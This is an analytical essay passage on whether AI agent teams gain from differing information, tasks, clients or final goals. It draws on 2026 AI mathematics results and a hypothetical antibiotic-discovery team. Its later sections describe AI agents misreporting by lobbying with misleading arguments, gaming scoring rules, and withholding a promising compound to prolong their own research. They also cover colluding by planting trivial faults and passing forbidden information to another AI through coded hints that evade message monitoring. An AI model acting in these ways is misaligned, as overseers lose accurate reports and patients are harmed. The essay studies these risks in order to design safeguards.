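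Other writers say superintelligence already exists. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl said corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things no individual can. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers who received carefully chosen information about the whole production process were better able to improve their own part of it. The workers had different jobs and needed more information, but the example doesn't depend on their having different values. Weyl also credits religions and companies with making communities more cohesive, which may involve making their members' aims more alike.

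Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from a group that promotes emerging technologies, gives different goals a larger role. It describes civilisation as a superintelligence with no overall goal, in which people and institutions make requests of one another and cooperate when each expects to benefit. The chapter recommends bringing AI systems into this network instead of building a single AI to run the world.

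Different goals can be useful in such a network because two parties who value things differently can often make a trade that pleases both. But Foresight judges success by whether each party does better by its own standards, which differs from performing well on a common task. A society could give everyone more of what they want without getting any closer to curing a particular disease. Foresight also values the specialised knowledge that trade encourages, but a firm can employ many specialists who all work on one product.

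### Whether AI agents escape the costs of disagreement

Singer and Garzino Demo claim that AI communities can have the benefits of diversity with few of its drawbacks. Diversity slows coordination in human groups and causes misunderstandings and personal tension. AI models with different designs do not resent one another, and many can work at once, so exploring an alternative that would take people years may require only some extra computing.

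They are probably right about resentment, but the mixed teams of models in the coordination game still worked together less well than uniform ones. The problems caused by conflicting aims also don't depend on feelings, since even a calm ward head would exaggerate to get more staff.

A standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how much conflicting aims can waste. Suppose two AI agents want the same week in a laboratory for different projects, and each values it at 100 hours of computing. They lobby for it by producing arguments. If one spends *x* hours on this and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability *x* / (*x* + *y*), so its expected gain is

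100*x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

This is largest when 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> = 1. The same holds for the other agent with *x* and *y* exchanged, so both spend 25 hours. Together they use up half the value of the week, and each has the same 50% chance as if neither had lobbied. With ten agents, the total rises to 90 hours.

Agents with a shared objective would compare the two projects and give the week to the better one. Comparing them also takes time, and lobbying has some value if it brings out useful facts. But a lobbyist gains just as much from an argument that misleads the laboratory as from one that informs it.

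### How AI solved famous problems in 2026

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a test of whether great discoveries need many minds. Most came from a single model, and often a single agent.

In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later described ten results that one internal model produced with about $2,000 of computing in total. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that two other models have since proved one of the ten in ordinary chat windows.

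On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of math results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

The major exception is the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September an OpenAI system proved that they can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents, all running on one unreleased model.

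OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and other groups to prove that it can break down. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful insights from each group and used them to guide further work, including that of the group that succeeded. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

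OpenAI used much of what Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. It explored many ideas, kept rival groups apart for a time and then pooled what they had learned. But every agent ran on the same base model, apart from an update during the work. An agent can also try to prove that fluids stay smooth without caring whether they do, and all of the agents were looking for a correct answer to the same question.

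We also cannot tell whether the problem needed thousands of agents, because OpenAI did not compare them with one agent that had the same amount of computing. The agents used a lot of computing. Willison (2026) calculates that all their text, including their work on other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same rate, the Navier-Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million.

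Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together in November. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then went far ahead. The two had different knowledge and abilities but shared a goal.

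One system that varies its own approach can evidently solve many problems that whole communities of people had failed to solve, though it may not solve all of them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and published results on only some of them. A more varied team might have solved others. Computers can check many of these proofs, so a system can try wild ideas and discard the ones that fail. Mistakes are harder to catch without such a check. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that three of the October manuscripts, all from a cluster without computer-checked proofs, had already been withdrawn.

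The prompt for the October problems included an instruction to find a full solution even if a problem was open. This instruction may have mattered because experts and students tend to avoid problems with a reputation for being hard. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems for this reason. The instruction may thus have served part of the purpose that Polanyi assigned to passion.

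Conflicting aims did matter among the companies, because rivalry set off the search and also got in the way of cooperation. OpenAI began its work after hearing that others had solved two of the prize problems, a rumour it later traced to Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. By Buckmaster's account, as Willison summarises it, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper on its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the pair announced a stronger solution of their own in November. Even while wanting credit for different people, the rivals agreed completely about what counts as a proof.

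### Four designs for a drug-discovery team

Medical researchers cannot check a drug as a computer checks a proof. Suppose a laboratory sets up a team of AI agents to find a new antibiotic. The agents propose compounds, study the evidence and recommend one for trials in people, which will take years. The laboratory could make its agents differ in four ways:

| Design | What differs | An example from the team |
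|---|---|---|
| Different information | What the agents have read or measured | One agent studies drugs that failed, and another studies bacteria from hospital patients |
| Different tasks | The agents' jobs or scoring rules, under one final goal | One agent earns points for new kinds of compound, and another for finding faults in them |
| Different clients | Whom each agent serves | One agent acts for patients, and another for the company that pays for the trials |
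| Different final goals | What each agent wants for its own sake | One agent wants to cure infections, and another wants to learn all it can about bacteria |

Giving the agents **different information** is the safest way to make them differ. The agent that has studied failed drugs may know that a similar compound once damaged patients' livers. It has no reason to hide this, and the others have no reason to distrust it. The agents could still waste the information by exchanging opinions instead of evidence, as those in the flag game did. If they were copies of one model, they would also still share its blind spots.

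**Different tasks** bring in the competing aims that Singer and Garzino Demo value, and the laboratory can still change them whenever it likes. They suggest keeping bold and cautious groups apart, because a manager who dislikes risk might stop a strange idea before anyone had developed it. The danger is that agents will pursue their scores at the expense of the drug. If the fault-finding agent earns a point for every real fault and loses nothing for a false alarm, it should report everything it can think of. If a false alarm costs *c* points, reporting a fault that is real with probability *p* pays only when

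*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of three points for a false report, the agent should report a fault only when it is more than 75% sure. The laboratory might choose a smaller penalty for false reports of faults that could kill someone. With either penalty, somebody has to find out which reported faults were real.

Giving AI agents **different clients** makes sense when people already disagree about what they want. Suppose the patients' agent asks for a tablet instead of an injection, which is worth 8 points to patients but leaves the company 3 points worse off. The company wants to hold the trial at two hospitals instead of ten, which is worth 6 points to the company but leaves patients 2 points worse off because of extra travel. Each side would refuse the other's request on its own, but if they agree to both, patients gain 6 points and the company gains 3.

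A single agent that knew all these numbers and added them up would choose the same plan. The patients might still want their own agent, because they have no guarantee that the company's agent would count their travel honestly. Separate agents therefore help mainly with trust and finding out what people want, but the laboratory has to expect slanted reports and lobbying. Lee and colleagues add that agents working for rich users might take most of a scarce resource, and suggest limiting how much each can claim.

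An agent with different final goals could pursue research that nobody would have assigned it. An agent that wants to understand bacteria might spend months on a harmless species and discover how it resists every known drug. It might also use up the laboratory's time on experiments that help no patient, or keep quiet about a promising compound because trials of it would end the agent's research. The laboratory could not solve this by changing a scoring rule, because the agent would care about bacteria whatever its score. If an agent's job is to find faults, its reports also become harder to trust when nobody knows what it wants.

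The same laboratory could get much of the benefit by assigning an agent to study harmless bacteria for six months. That would fail only if nobody thought of the assignment. A team could reduce this risk by letting each agent spend some time on whatever it considers most promising for the shared goal.

Giving agents different tasks may eventually give them different final goals. The Foresight chapter points out that evolution favoured parents who looked after their children because this spread their genes, but parents now love their children for their own sake. If developers train an agent to find faults for long enough, it might likewise come to want faults to exist. A laboratory that wants to be able to change its agents' tasks has a reason to watch for this.

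### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they should. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to.

Giving everyone the same goal removes only some of the danger. Two agents on the antibiotic team might each assume the other has tested a compound on kidney cells, so neither tests it. A group can also behave badly even when each agent in it is good. Lee and colleagues cite research in which groups of agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none.

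Collusion threatens any plan to make agents check each other. The inventing agent could put harmless, obvious faults into its proposals for the fault-finder to report. The fault-finder would earn its points, the inventor would correct the faults, and both would look productive while a serious fault went unmentioned. They would not need an explicit agreement. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which competing AI agents divided up a market without being told to.

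Reading the agents' messages would not always expose such a deal either. The Foresight chapter describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave investment advice while knowing bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. It could talk about the weather, though. When someone asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint. Copies of one model may be especially good at this, since similar models are better at guessing each other's secret words. That is a reason to run the inventor and the fault-finder on different base models, even if they have the same final goal.

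Differences in values can also give reckless agents an advantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch. If we extend their example so that each trip lets the ten reckless owners enlarge their combined fleet by 10%, while the others' fleet stays the same size, the reckless owners would have more than half the boats after 24 trips.

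Bariach and Law think AI agents are in a worse position than the captains, because the agents have no reliable laws or reputations to reward restraint. A developer cannot avoid the problem by giving all its own agents good values, since those agents will meet agents from other developers.

### When every agent shares the same mistake

The opposite worry is that all the agents might have the wrong goal. Suppose the laboratory has trained its team to find the compound that kills the most bacteria in a dish, and every agent treats this as its final goal. They might recommend a compound that also destroys patients' kidneys. An agent that lacked only information about kidney damage could get it from another agent, but if none of them cares about kidney damage, none has a reason to mention it.

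Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate the danger of uniform thinking with the 2008 financial crisis, which nearly every major economic model failed to predict because economists made the same assumptions about markets. An economist with ordinary values but different evidence could have corrected that mistake, because it was about facts. When a group shares a mistake about values, its members are less able to correct it themselves. Appointing a critic would help only if the critic's instructions specified what to protect, and whoever wrote them might share the mistake.

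Whether different values make the team safer depends on how it takes decisions. Suppose each attempt to train an agent has a 5% chance of producing a faulty one, which supports a harmful plan that a sound agent would oppose. The laboratory can use five copies of one agent, or five agents whose faults are independent. The table gives the chance that the harmful plan goes ahead:

| Who has to support the plan | Five copies | Five independent agents |
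|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 5% | 23% |
| A majority | 5% | 0.1% |
| All five | 5% | 0.00003% |

Independent agents are more dangerous than copies if any one agent can act alone, because there are more chances that one of them is faulty, but they are much safer if a majority has to agree. Requiring all five to agree prevents almost every harmful plan, but it also lets a single faulty agent block good plans, and the team has a 23% chance of containing one.

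In this example, the laboratory tried to give all five agents the same good goal in separate attempts, so that a mistake in one would be unlikely to appear in the others. This independence protects against a faulty value without requiring anyone to build agents with deliberately different goals.

Real attempts would not be fully independent, since even rival companies' models make very similar value choices. If four of the five percentage points in the example came from a mistake that all developers make, the harmful plan would go ahead at least 4% of the time under every voting rule. In that case, people outside the team are the better safeguard. Weyl warns that AI systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable. A doctor who sees the recommended compound can object to the risk to patients' kidneys, whatever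 the agents' goals.

Foresight has another reason to avoid a single dominant AI. If a government believed that a rival was about to build an AI able to take over the world, it might attack first, even if such an AI were impossible. Several AI systems of similar power would make a takeover less plausible. They would need to have different owners, or at least be unable to act together, but they would not need different final goals.

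### Shared rules, different aims

Since people want different things, agents that serve them will often have different aims, whether or not this makes the group more intelligent. Foresight proposes agreeing on rules instead of goals. It compares civilisation to seL4, the small core of an operating system, which enforces a few simple rules and leaves specialised knowledge to the programs that run on it. It also praises the United States Constitution for setting institutions with limited powers against one another. This slows government, but Foresight accepts the delay as necessary to avoid tyranny.

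Lee and colleagues likewise think that agents with their own objectives become a society only when they share rules. Agents that meet on the open internet, with no common way to settle disputes, are not a society. But rules that are too strict can stop agents from acting independently, and rules that suit a few agents may fail for many. Taking turns, for example, might work for ten agents but fail when thousands flood the channel to get in first.

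A laboratory whose agents serve different clients could adopt three rules. Agents must record each experiment before they see its result, so they can't hide those that turn out badly for their clients. A finding counts only after an agent for a different client has reproduced it, which gives the patients' agent a reason to look for errors in the company's work. The laboratory's scientists decide in advance how to choose among the compounds, then make the choice themselves. These rules work much as Wikipedia's do for editors with opposed politics. They can't settle claims that nobody can check, such as how much pain a typical patient would accept for a faster cure, and they fail if the agents collude.

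Rules also need someone to enforce them. Foresight expects the parties to support a common framework as long as each is small compared with the rest, because each then depends on the others to get what it wants. An agent or company that grew nearly as large as everyone else combined could ignore the framework.

The Foresight chapter goes further and says we need not worry about what AI systems want, as long as they can get it only through voluntary cooperation. This overlooks people outside the bargain. Suppose the drug company's agent sells large amounts of the new antibiotic to an agent that buys for cattle farms. Both clients gain, and both agents follow the rules. But heavy use on farms helps resistant bacteria spread, and patients who had no part in the sale may die of infections the drug would once have cured. A rule against such sales would protect them, but the people who write the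 rules must first agree that those patients' lives matter more than cheaper beef.
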